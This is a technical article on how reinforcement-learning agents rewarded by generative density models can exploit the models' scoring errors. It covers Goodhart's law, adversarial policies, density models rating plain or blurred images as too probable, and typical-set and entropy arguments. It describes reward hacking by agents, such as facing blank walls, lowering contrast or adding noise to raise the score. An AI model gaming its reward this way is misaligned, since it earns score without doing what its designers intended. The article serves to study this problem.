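# How agents can exploit generative models that score novelty or complexity

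## Scoring what an agent sees with a generative model

A generative model is a machine-learning model that imitates the distribution of its training data. One trained on photographs can produce new pictures that look like photographs. Many generative models can also compute a number for how probable a given picture is, and researchers call these density models. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) lists data compression, anomaly detection and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs (inputs from a different source than the training data) among the uses of such numbers. Some researchers have also turned them into rewards for AI agents.

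An agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot simulator, and receives observations from it. In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a reward, a number after each action, and training makes it more likely to do whatever brings more reward. Usually a person writes the reward for one task. When a density model supplies the reward instead, training pushes the agent towards observations that earn a good score, even if the score is wrong. An exploit is behaviour that raises the score without producing what the designers wanted it to measure, whether or not the agent intends this. How easily exploits arise depends on where the scores are wrong and how the agent can change what it observes.

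### Probability, surprisal and code length

The basic quantity is the log-likelihood of an input x, log p(x), which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to x. Surprisal is the negative of the log-likelihood, −log p(x), and is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2.

A simple model generates strips of four pixels, each black or white. The first pixel is black or white with probability 1/2, and each later pixel matches its left neighbour with probability 3/4. An all-black strip then has probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 27/128, or about 0.21, and a surprisal of about 2.2 bits. A strip that alternates between black and white has probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/128, and a surprisal of 7 bits.

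These are, up to rounding, real bits of storage. *Ranking LLMs by compression* (2024) explains why using arithmetic coding, a method that starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each symbol, multiplies the interval's width by the probability the model gave that symbol. A probable sequence leaves a wide interval, so a few binary digits can specify a point inside it. The number of digits comes to the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities, which is the surprisal, so the less probable a sequence is under the model, the more bits it takes to compress. The all-black strip needs about 2.2 bits, while the alternating strip needs 7, more than the 4 bits it would take to write the pixels down one by one. Ho, Lohn and Abbeel (2019), in *Compression with Flows via Local Bits-Back Coding*, point out that codes of about this length are guaranteed to exist for any likelihood-based model, although a fast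 way of computing them is not.

The code length depends on the model's probabilities, not the true ones. Suppose the strips come from coin flips, so that every strip is equally likely. Their entropy, the average surprisal under the true distribution, is 4 bits, but the model above would use about 4.6 bits per strip on average. *Lossless Compression with Latent Variable Models* (2021) derives the general rule that the expected code length is the entropy of the source plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. An observation can therefore score as surprising because its source is unpredictable or because the model is wrong about the source, and the score alone does not show which.

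Larger pictures have larger surprisals, so papers usually report bits per dimension, the surprisal in bits divided by the number of values in the input. *StAD* (2026), a paper on fast likelihood computation, writes this as −log p(x) / (D log 2) plus a constant, where D is the number of values and the constant allows for the scale of the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour images, *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) set a record of 2.99 bits per dimension, and Shen and colleagues reached 2.50 in 2025. Each image has 3,072 values, and plain storage uses 8 bits for each, so at 2.50 bits per dimension the average image takes 7,680 bits instead of 24,576. Even a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension between two of these images is about 307 bits, which makes one more than 10⁹² times as probable as the other.

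Likelihood can be misleading even without an agent involved. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but many models spread a density over continuous values, and a density has no upper limit. A model could reach arbitrarily high likelihoods by placing ever taller and narrower spikes on the 256 permitted values, while learning nothing about pictures. Shen and colleagues explain that the standard remedy is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every value before fitting the density.

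### Which models give exact likelihoods

Four families of model recur in this literature. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sorts them by whether they give an exact likelihood or only a bound or approximation.

Autoregressive models put the values of an input in some order and predict each one from those before it. The strip model is a small example. The probability of the whole input is the product p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. Each factor is a proper probability, so the product is exact. Most language models are autoregressive.

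Normalizing flows use a reversible function to map an input x to a point z in a simple distribution, often a bell curve in many dimensions. The log-likelihood of x is log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|, where the second term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around x. This likelihood is also exact, and *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) presents flows and autoregressive models as the two ways to get an exact likelihood.

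Variational autoencoders pair an encoder, which compresses the input into a short hidden code, with a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the code. Computing the exact likelihood would require summing over every possible hidden code, which is intractable, so the model provides a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* shows that the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood equals the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over hidden codes and the correct one. An input can therefore look surprising merely because the encoder handles it badly, and an agent rewarded for surprise would be rewarded for finding such inputs.

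Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data in many small steps. Their likelihoods come from a bound, or from solving a differential equation that carries an image smoothly into noise. In practice, the likelihoods from the equation are usually approximate, because the learned network and the numerical solution are both approximate. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) makes this point, whereas *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* described them as exact. In *StAD*, two ways of estimating the likelihood from one model differed on average by about 0.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on ImageNet pictures of the same size, and the larger difference amounts to about 215 bits per image.

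Generative adversarial networks, another well-known family, produce samples without defining any explicit density, so they cannot supply this kind of score.

### From a score to a reward

One use of the score is to reward high likelihood, which keeps an agent close to the familiar. The main reason to do this is imitation. Writing a reward function by hand is laborious and often leads to behaviour that nobody wanted, whereas video of competent behaviour is plentiful. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) trained a video model on recordings of experts, then rewarded an agent with ln p(next frame | frames so far) plus a weighted bonus for exploration. The method needs no record of the experts' actions. The rationale is that if the agent's observations are probable under a model of expert video, the agent is probably behaving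 like an expert.

Reversing the sign gives a reward for novelty, which is meant to encourage exploration. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that many problems have a reward of zero for almost every state and action, so an ordinary agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it stumbles on the goal. An intrinsic reward, computed from the agent's own observations and models rather than from task success, gives it something to learn from in the meantime. In a small environment, the agent can count its visits and receive a reward of 1/√N for a state it has visited N times. Counting is useless for camera images because they almost never repeat exactly, but a density model can replace the counter. Another version rewards the agent with the surprisal of the next state given the current state and action.

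Prediction error is closely related to surprisal. For a model that predicts with a bell curve of fixed width, surprisal is squared error multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including Atari games, and found that they performed surprisingly well by the games' own standards. More often, designers combine an intrinsic reward, such as prediction error, with the task reward. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the usual formula as α times the intrinsic reward plus β times the task reward. The weights then affect whether the agent pursues the task or exploits the intrinsic reward.

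The remaining use is to reward the agent for an observation's estimated complexity, meaning how much structure it contains. Raw code length is a poor estimate because pure noise is incompressible and would score highest. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, proposed rewarding progress in compression instead, which is how much the model improves as it learns a new regularity. His example is a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new geometric pattern that the model can easily learn, and each blue box holds a generator of white noise. The model makes no progress on the noise, so the best policy is to open the next red box.

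Other designs reward an agent for the complexity of the scene itself. Such an agent would lose reward by flattening intricate surroundings, so some people see the reward as a safety measure. In *How to Pick Strawberries Safely*, Buckley, O'Hare and Collier (2022) hoped that a reward for visual complexity would make agents respect existing structure. This depends entirely on whether the complexity estimate responds to structure and not to something that merely resembles it.

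### Passive error and selected error

Every score is wrong on some inputs, and how much this matters depends on how the inputs are chosen. Suppose a score ranks a million images correctly except for one plain grey image, which it places far above the rest. A test on a random sample will almost certainly miss the error, and the score will look nearly perfect. But a search for the highest-scoring image will return the grey one every time, however accurate the score is on average.

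This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple version in which the measure equals the true goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the damage is mild. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that statistical dependence between the error and the goal can also matter a great deal.

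Nobody has a general theory of what those tails look like for density models, but there is reason to worry. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how strong optimisation can go beyond the typical cases in which a measure and a goal are correlated. Density models learn from training data, and far from that data, little constrains an individual score except the requirement that all the probabilities add up to one.

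A measure can also reward a feature that is only correlated with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a learned reward that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on this reward yields longer answers without improving their quality. Smoothness could cause a similar problem in images, since smooth regions are easy to predict, and many density models rate simple, unfamiliar images as more probable than their own training data.

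*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) compared unusual inputs with selected ones, though in game-playing agents rather than density models. Most of the victims, simulated robots that had learned to compete by playing against copies of themselves, coped with unusual inputs but failed on optimised ones. In a game where a runner must get past a blocker, a blocker that lay limp or moved at random looked unusual to the runner but won less than 1% of the time. A normal trained blocker won 47%, and one trained specifically against that runner won 86% without ever standing up. When the researchers hid that blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games, so the blocker's success came from what the runner saw and not from physical obstruction. The pattern was less clear in a penalty shootout, where limp and random opponents already won 30% to 50% of the time.

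### Editing pixels and acting in the world

The blocker in that experiment could change the runner's observations only by moving its own body. Most earlier research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, gave the attacker direct control of the pixels. Gleave and colleagues illustrate the difference with self-driving cars. A pedestrian can affect what the car's camera records, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

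An agent rewarded by a generative model can usually change what it sees only by acting. It can turn its camera to a wall, stand still, knock things over or stay beside a flickering screen, but it generally cannot produce one exact pattern of 3,072 pixel values. A fooling image found by searching over pixels therefore proves that the score has a flaw, but does not show whether any agent could exploit it. An agent can much more easily exploit a broad error, such as one that covers blank walls in general, than an error that depends on one particular arrangement of pixels.

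This restriction is weaker than it may look. The blocker learned its strategy in less than 3% of the timesteps used to train the runner, without access to the runner's internal workings. A reinforcement-learning agent likewise needs only the reward numbers. The restriction nearly disappears when the agent makes the scored object itself. A program that draws a picture, or a language model whose text is scored for novelty, controls the scoring model's input almost directly.

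Which of the model's errors an agent can exploit depends on what the agent is rewarded for. If the model assigns too high a probability to blank walls, an agent rewarded for probable observations can easily earn reward by looking at them. An agent rewarded for surprise can't exploit this error, which only makes it more likely to overlook blank walls.

| What the reward pays for | Purpose | Error that would pay | Where an agent might find it |
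|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Imitating recorded behaviour, staying with the familiar | The model gives too much probability to observations unlike its training data | A blank wall, a motionless scene |
| Low likelihood | Exploring when task rewards are rare | The model gives too little probability to familiar things, or the score counts permanent randomness as novelty | Static on a screen, rolling dice |
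| Estimated complexity | Building or preserving structure | The estimate counts disorder or fine texture as structure | Rubble, clutter, visual noise |

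## Which images density models rate as too probable

The suggestion that an agent could earn reward by looking at a blank wall rests on research that involved no agents. Most of this research was on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, where researchers planned to flag unfamiliar images by their low likelihood. They trained a density model on one collection of images and then computed likelihoods for another. The studies below mostly used standard collections and did not search for images that would score well, so these errors occur even when nobody selects for them.

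### House numbers and photographs

The best-known result comes from *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of things like dogs, horses and trucks. The model gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10. The researchers had expected lower ones, because the training data contained no house numbers. They found the same with a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives their averages in bits per dimension, where lower means more probable.

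| Images | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| New images from the same collection | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Images from an unfamiliar collection | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| A single flat shade | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The gap between house numbers and new CIFAR-10 pictures is about 1.07 bits per dimension, or roughly 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of SVHN scores was higher, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. A Glow trained on SVHN needed 2.057 bits per dimension for new house numbers, only 0.33 fewer than the model trained on animals and vehicles. Unfamiliarity therefore had a much smaller effect than the difference between the two kinds of picture.

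An image of one flat shade is the extreme case. A plain grey square takes about 1,800 bits to encode (0.589 bits per dimension), while an average new CIFAR-10 picture takes about 10,600. Random pixels, by contrast, take nearly twice the 8 bits per value of plain storage. Nalisnick and colleagues also "greyed" real pictures by moving every pixel value towards the middle of the range, which raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

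Other pairs of collections gave similar results. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, rated SVHN's house numbers as more probable than faces. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, rated SVHN as much more probable than ImageNet images, and CIFAR-10 and its sister set CIFAR-100 as modestly more probable. The effect runs in only one direction. The model trained on SVHN rated CIFAR-10 pictures as less probable than house numbers, and the model trained on MNIST rated clothing as less probable than handwritten digits.

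The researchers then tested whether something particular to Glow caused the effect. They also found it in a second flow model, in PixelCNN (an autoregressive model), and in a variational autoencoder. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged.

*WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently reported the same effect. It measured the effect by AUROC, here the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher likelihood than a random unfamiliar one. A perfect detector scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 7.5% against SVHN, so it gave the house number the higher likelihood in more than nine pairs out of ten. The effect was milder for a variational autoencoder trained on clothing and tested on digits,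 which scored 42.3%.

The same Glow scored 100% against random noise and 93.8% against small ImageNet pictures, so likelihood does reject some unfamiliar inputs. It scored 50.6% against upside-down CIFAR-10 pictures. An upside-down horse is quite unlike anything in the training data, yet its likelihood was about the same as that of an upright one.

### Likelihood and compressed size

House numbers, flat shades and greyed pictures all look simple. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested whether simplicity was what they had in common. They trained Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10 and compared twelve image collections.

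PixelCNN++ assigned the highest likelihoods to flat-colour images, followed by handwritten characters, digits, clothing and house numbers. All of these had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, while faces, traffic signs and random noise had lower ones. Compared with new CIFAR-10 images, average surprisal was about a ninth as large for flat images, about half as large for house numbers and nearly four times as large for noise. Apart from noise, the unfamiliar datasets that ranked below CIFAR-10 did so only narrowly, with AUROCs no higher than 67%.

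To measure simplicity, the researchers losslessly compressed each image with PNG and two other formats and recorded the file size. Likelihood fell as file size rose. The correlation was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, where −1 would be a perfect straight line, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. File size alone was almost exactly as bad as the CIFAR-10 models at telling house numbers from photographs, with an AUROC of 7.7% against their 8.3%.

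These correlations pool twelve collections, including flat colours and pure noise, and a few extreme groups can produce a strong correlation even when the two quantities are only loosely related within each group. A separate experiment by Serrà and colleagues partly avoids this problem. They averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until a single block filled the picture with one flat colour. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew, and differences in subject matter cannot explain the rise because every picture came from the same noise.

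*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) compared an ordinary PixelCNN with a version that used only a small patch around each pixel. Both were trained on CIFAR-10, and both needed 2.13 bits per dimension for the house numbers in SVHN. On new CIFAR-10 pictures the ordinary model did better, needing 3.12 bits per dimension against 3.25. What the ordinary model had learned about the larger layout of photographs made no measurable difference to its score on SVHN.

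Their CelebA faces were slightly less probable than CIFAR-10, at 3.33. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) repeated the SVHN result, but also found that a flow trained on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels rated faces as more probable than the training photographs. So whether a kind of picture is rated as too probable depends on the model's training data, and perhaps on the resolution.

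### Sketches and renditions

Digits and house numbers look little like what a robot's camera would see. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) looked at more ordinary objects, almost as an aside, in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*. They wanted to generate unusual but realistic ImageNet pictures, and they wanted a way to tell which pictures were unusual. They tried DenseFlow, a flow model that had the best published likelihoods on ImageNet at the time.

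Real ImageNet photographs had an average surprisal of 3.4, apparently in bits per dimension. Renditions of objects in other styles averaged 2.5 and sketches only 1.2, so the model assigned them far higher probability than photographs, even though such pictures are rare in the training data. The researchers' own unusual pictures also had lower surprisal (2.8) than ordinary samples from the same generator (3.3). A search for novelty based on this score would have ranked the unusual pictures below the ordinary ones.

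The diffusion model in that study did no better. Its likelihood estimates for 2,000 ImageNet photographs correlated poorly with two standard measures of how many similar images lie close to each one.

### Newer models

Most of these models are old by the field's standards, but measurements since 2024 mostly show the same problem in better ones.

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) repeats the original test with a score-based diffusion model. The model was trained on CIFAR-10 but still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN. Fitting the diffusion model to an image classifier's internal features instead of to pixels separated the two datasets much better, so the problem seems specific to pixel-level likelihoods. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) also reports higher likelihoods for SVHN from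 models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, and finds the effect strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones.

The link with compressed size also holds for diffusion models. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) found a 97% correlation between a diffusion model's likelihoods for 256 by 256 pixel face images and the amount of information in those images, measured by PNG size. They also found that blurring an image raises its likelihood.

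*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. It ranks the CIFAR-10 test images from most to least probable under several models and compares the rankings. Using a single dataset avoids the concern about pooled collections. The rank correlation between probability and simplicity, measured by JPEG file size, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and 0.73 for iGPT, an autoregressive model of the same general type as a language model. The models also produced similar rankings. The correlation between the diffusion model's ranking and PixelCNN++'s was 0.89, although the two models work quite differently and were trained on different data.

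Lu and colleagues then tried to break the pattern by training a new model on only the tenth of the training set that a model had rated least probable, which was also the most cluttered. Next they trained on a single cluttered picture. Even after training on that one picture, the iGPT ranking correlated at about 0.95 with the ranking from full training, and Glow's at 0.84 to 0.89. A shortage of complicated training pictures is therefore unlikely to cause the pattern, and adding more would probably not remove it.

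Their title claims more than this. Two of the six networks, I-JEPA and DINOv2, learn features of images and do not define a density, so Lu and colleagues had to construct a score for them. I-JEPA's scores followed the pattern less closely, with a correlation of 0.58. DINOv2's scores did not match those of the density models, and their correlations with three of the models were close to zero. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of CIFAR-10, which may be right, but they did not show it.

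Results on ImageNet are more mixed. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) plotted the log-probabilities of 50,000 ImageNet images and found a separate peak at the high end, made up of the black-and-white photographs. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) ranked ImageNet images within each category by a score that combines a model's densities with and without the category label. Among the hammerhead shark images it shows, fairly simple compositions ranked highest when the weight ω was low, and more complex scenes did when it was high.

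*Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) reports the opposite result, with its model giving higher densities to sharper ImageNet pictures than to blurrier ones. The paper shows only the pictures at the two ends of the ranking and gives no correlation over the whole set, so this is weaker evidence than the results of Lu and colleagues. It does suggest that the pattern may not hold for every model.

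Fitting the training data better does not reliably help a model detect unfamiliar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trained flows of different sizes on CelebA and found that those with better likelihoods on faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures. The models in these studies are all research models trained mostly on standard datasets, not large commercial image generators.

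### What an exploiter could take from this

These measurements suggest that an agent rewarded for high likelihood could earn reward most easily from images with flat colour, plain backgrounds, low contrast, blur or missing colour. In a room, it might get such images by facing a wall at close range, putting its lens out of focus or switching off the light. With the 2018 Glow as the scorer, an agent that swapped an average CIFAR-10 view for a flat grey one would gain about 8,800 bits of log-likelihood per image.

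No real wall is perfectly flat, but one could still be rated too probable, because likelihood rises gradually as images are block-averaged, greyed or blurred. A reinforcement learning agent improves by trial and error, so it can follow a gradual increase much more easily than it can find an isolated peak. The errors also cover whole kinds of image, and different models largely share them, so an agent would not need to know which model was scoring it.

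These errors would steer an agent rewarded for surprise towards clutter and noise, and away from new objects that look plain. The high probability DenseFlow assigns to sketches suggests that such a reward could badly undervalue these objects.

Measurements on a fixed set of images cannot show whether an agent would find these regions or could reach them. A simulated world may contain no blank walls, or the agent may lose too much task reward by standing in front of one. The scoring model may also differ from the ones in these studies. For example, the video reward of Escontrela and colleagues scores each frame given the frames before it, so a sudden cut to grey could be very improbable even if a grey frame on its own is not. A model that keeps learning from the agent's observations will also change its scores as the agent moves.

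## Why the best-scoring input is not a typical one

The models in those studies were all imperfect, but better training could remove only part of the problem. Even a model that matches its data exactly can give its highest score to an input that the data would practically never contain.

### A biased coin and a bell curve

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and someone tosses it 1,000 times. Each head has a surprisal of 0.737 bits and each tail 1.322 bits. A sequence with 600 heads, the expected number, has a total surprisal of about 971 bits, while a sequence of all heads has about 737 bits. All heads is therefore the most probable sequence, more than 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads.

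Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 1,000 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, but nobody will ever see it, because its probability is only about 10⁻²²². Each sequence with 600 heads is far less probable, but there are more than 10²⁹⁰ of them. The number of heads rarely strays more than 50 from 600, so nearly every sequence the coin produces has a surprisal within 30 bits of the entropy, which is 971 bits. These sequences make up the typical set. The all-heads sequence lies far outside it, even though the model describes the coin perfectly.

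A standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension) also has its highest density far from its typical samples when it has 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image. The log-density of a point x is a constant minus ½‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre, so the density is highest at the centre. A sample's squared distance is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1 each. Samples therefore lie about √3,072, or 55.4, from the centre, and almost never more than 3 units nearer or farther. The log-density is higher at the centre than at a typical sample by half of 3,072, or 1,536 nats (the unit of surprisal for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). This difference is 0.72 bits per dimension.

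Samples rarely fall near the centre because there is so little volume there. At half the typical distance, the density is e¹¹⁵² times as high, but a thin shell has only 1/e²¹²⁹ of the volume it would have at the typical distance. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. Its samples never look like the grey image, although that image has the highest density. An optimiser that climbed the density would therefore go straight to an image that someone checking the model's samples would miss.

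### How entropy enters the reward

An agent's behaviour produces some distribution q of observations, and a model p scores them. Write E_q for the average over q. The KL divergence is KL(q,p) = E_q[log q(x)] − E_q[log p(x)], and the average of log q(x) over q is minus the entropy, −H(q). Rearranging gives

E_q[log p(x)] = −KL(q,p) − H(q).

This is the code-length rule with its sign reversed, except that the agent now has some control over the source. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, used the identity to explain the house-number result. If house numbers have much lower entropy than photographs, they can score higher on average even under a perfect model of the photographs. The paper does not measure either entropy, which is very hard to do for images. It also shows when an average advantage carries over to single images. If the average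 gap is μ and the two sets of scores have a combined variance of σ², a random image from the simpler source outscores a random image from the other source with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ².

The identity implies that a likelihood reward can favor a poor imitator over a perfect one. Suppose the reward is meant to teach an agent to behave like the biased coin. A perfect imitator has a KL divergence of 0 and an entropy of 971 bits, so its average reward is −971. An agent that produces only heads has a KL divergence of 737 bits and an entropy of 0, so its reward is −737, which is 234 bits higher. The same arithmetic applies to VIPER, the video reward of Escontrela and colleagues, apart from its exploration bonus, because the log-likelihoods of successive frames add up to that of the whole video.

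The agent can also gain from a less extreme change. Suppose its observations follow the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian exactly, and the agent then shrinks every deviation from the mean by a tenth, for example by lowering a camera's contrast. This leaves the average image unchanged, lowers the entropy by about 324 nats and raises the KL divergence by only 32 nats, so the agent gains about 292 nats per image.

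An agent rewarded for surprisal can do the reverse. If it adds enough independent noise to raise every standard deviation by a tenth, and changes nothing else in the scene, surprisal rises by about 323 nats, of which 293 are entropy and the rest are KL divergence. If the model then learns the noise perfectly, the KL divergence falls to 0, but the entropy remains and the agent keeps being rewarded for it.

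The reward for each observation depends only on log p(x), not on entropy and divergence separately, so randomness does not raise the reward by itself. Under the biased-coin model, 1,000 tosses of a fair coin have an average negative log-likelihood of about 1,029 bits, but a fixed sequence of 1,000 tails has 1,322. Noise is an easy way to produce improbable observations because the agent does not have to search for them. An agent that stares at one strange object can also get a very low likelihood, even though its observations do not vary.

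### The second-order expansion

In their 2018 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate condition for an unfamiliar source q to outscore the training distribution p*. They replaced the log-likelihood with a quadratic approximation around a reference image x₀, which gives

E_q[log p] − E_p*[log p] ≈ ∇log p(x₀)ᵀ(E_q[x] − E_p*[x]) + ½ Tr{∇²log p(x₀)(Σ_q − Σ_p*)}.

The first term multiplies the slope of the log-likelihood at x₀ by the difference between the two average images. It is positive if the unfamiliar images differ on average from the familiar ones in a direction that raises the likelihood. In the second term, each Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how much a source's pixel values vary around x₀ and how they vary together. The matrix ∇²log p(x₀) is the curvature, or how fast the slope changes in each direction, and Tr (the trace) adds up the products. Near a peak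 the curvature is negative, so this term is positive if the unfamiliar images vary less than the familiar ones.

For house numbers and CIFAR-10 the average images are similar, so the researchers set the slope term to zero. They then worked out the curvature for a version of Glow that stretches space by the same amount for every input. This version had also rated house numbers as more probable. The difference in expected log-likelihood comes to

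(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ².

The values 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are how much lower SVHN's variance is than CIFAR-10's in the three colour channels. The α's come from the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the bell curve to which the flow maps images. None of these terms can be negative, whatever weights the network has learned. This fits the earlier findings that longer training and averaging five models made no difference. It also explains why greying images raises their likelihood, since greying reduces the variance. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller spread.

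The expansion is exact for the standard Gaussian and gives the same 292 nats for lower contrast. It is crude for real images, as the researchers acknowledged, and the phrase "sits inside of" implies more than the means and variances show. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, point out that a ball in the hole of a doughnut can have the same mean as the doughnut and less variance in each dimension without touching it. They also fitted a single Gaussian with correlations between pixels to CIFAR-10. It gave new CIFAR-10 pictures an average log-likelihood of about 5,060 and pictures of house numbers an average of about −199,300.

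The expansion is exact for that Gaussian too, so the reversal must come from the covariances. Curvature is greatest in directions where the training pictures hardly vary, and a source that varies more in those few directions can score much lower even if every pixel varies less. A gap that large should be replicated, but the mathematical point holds without replication. Lowering contrast still raises the score because it shrinks variation in every direction at once, but switching to a different scene with less varied pixels may not.

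The expansion also treats the training data as a single cluster. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, considered data that fall into separate clusters, such as shoes and trousers. A flow that maps such data to one bell curve tends to assign high density to the gap between the clusters. In a two-dimensional test, points in the gap had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of the real data. When the researchers gave the flow a two-peaked base distribution, the average for points in the gap fell to −40.11. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a simpler example, in which a single fitted bell curve peaks at zero, a value highly atypical of the data.

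An optimiser might therefore blend familiar things in ways that never occur. But this cannot be the main cause of the results on images, because Kamoi and Kobayashi still saw the effect in models trained on a single type of clothing, which have no gap between types.

### Typical sets or estimation error

Researchers disagree about whether the high scores are mistakes. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) argued that unfamiliar images may be like the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian, which has high density but lies outside the typical set. Their model of clothing images rated an all-black image highest, but they never saw it generate one. They therefore proposed a typicality test, which rejects inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) similarly argue that likelihood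 can fail to detect outliers even when the model is not badly calibrated.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to the models. They object that the typical set is not special. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, one could replace a single sequence in the typical set with the all-heads sequence. The new set would be the same size and have a slightly higher total probability, so size and probability give no reason to exclude the all-heads sequence.

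Their main objection is that the typical-set account requires the true CIFAR-10 distribution to produce pictures of house numbers, if only very rarely. They think it is more reasonable to assume that the two kinds of picture do not overlap, so the correct probability of a house number is zero. They admit that nobody can test this assumption.

Zhang and colleagues show how small the error could be. Suppose a million familiar inputs are equally probable, and a model wrongly moves 1% of the total probability to 10,000 unfamiliar ones. Each unfamiliar input is now slightly more probable than each familiar one, but the average surprisal of familiar data has risen by only about 0.01 nats. With 100 unfamiliar inputs, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same effect and raises the average surprisal by only about 0.0001 nats.

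An optimiser makes the problem even worse because it needs only one bad input. If the model moves 0.1% of its probability to a single input, that input becomes about 1,000 times as probable as any familiar one. The average surprisal of familiar data rises by only about 0.001 nats, which nobody would notice.

The measurements in the 2018 paper allow a rough estimate for real images. The Glow model trained on house numbers used about 6,319 bits to encode each new one, so there are at most about 2⁶³¹⁹ typical house numbers. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 used about 7,339 bits for each house number, which corresponds to a probability of about 2⁻⁷³³⁹. All typical house numbers together therefore have a probability of at most about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ under the CIFAR-10 model. This would explain why that model never generates house numbers, and no test on real photographs could detect an error that small.

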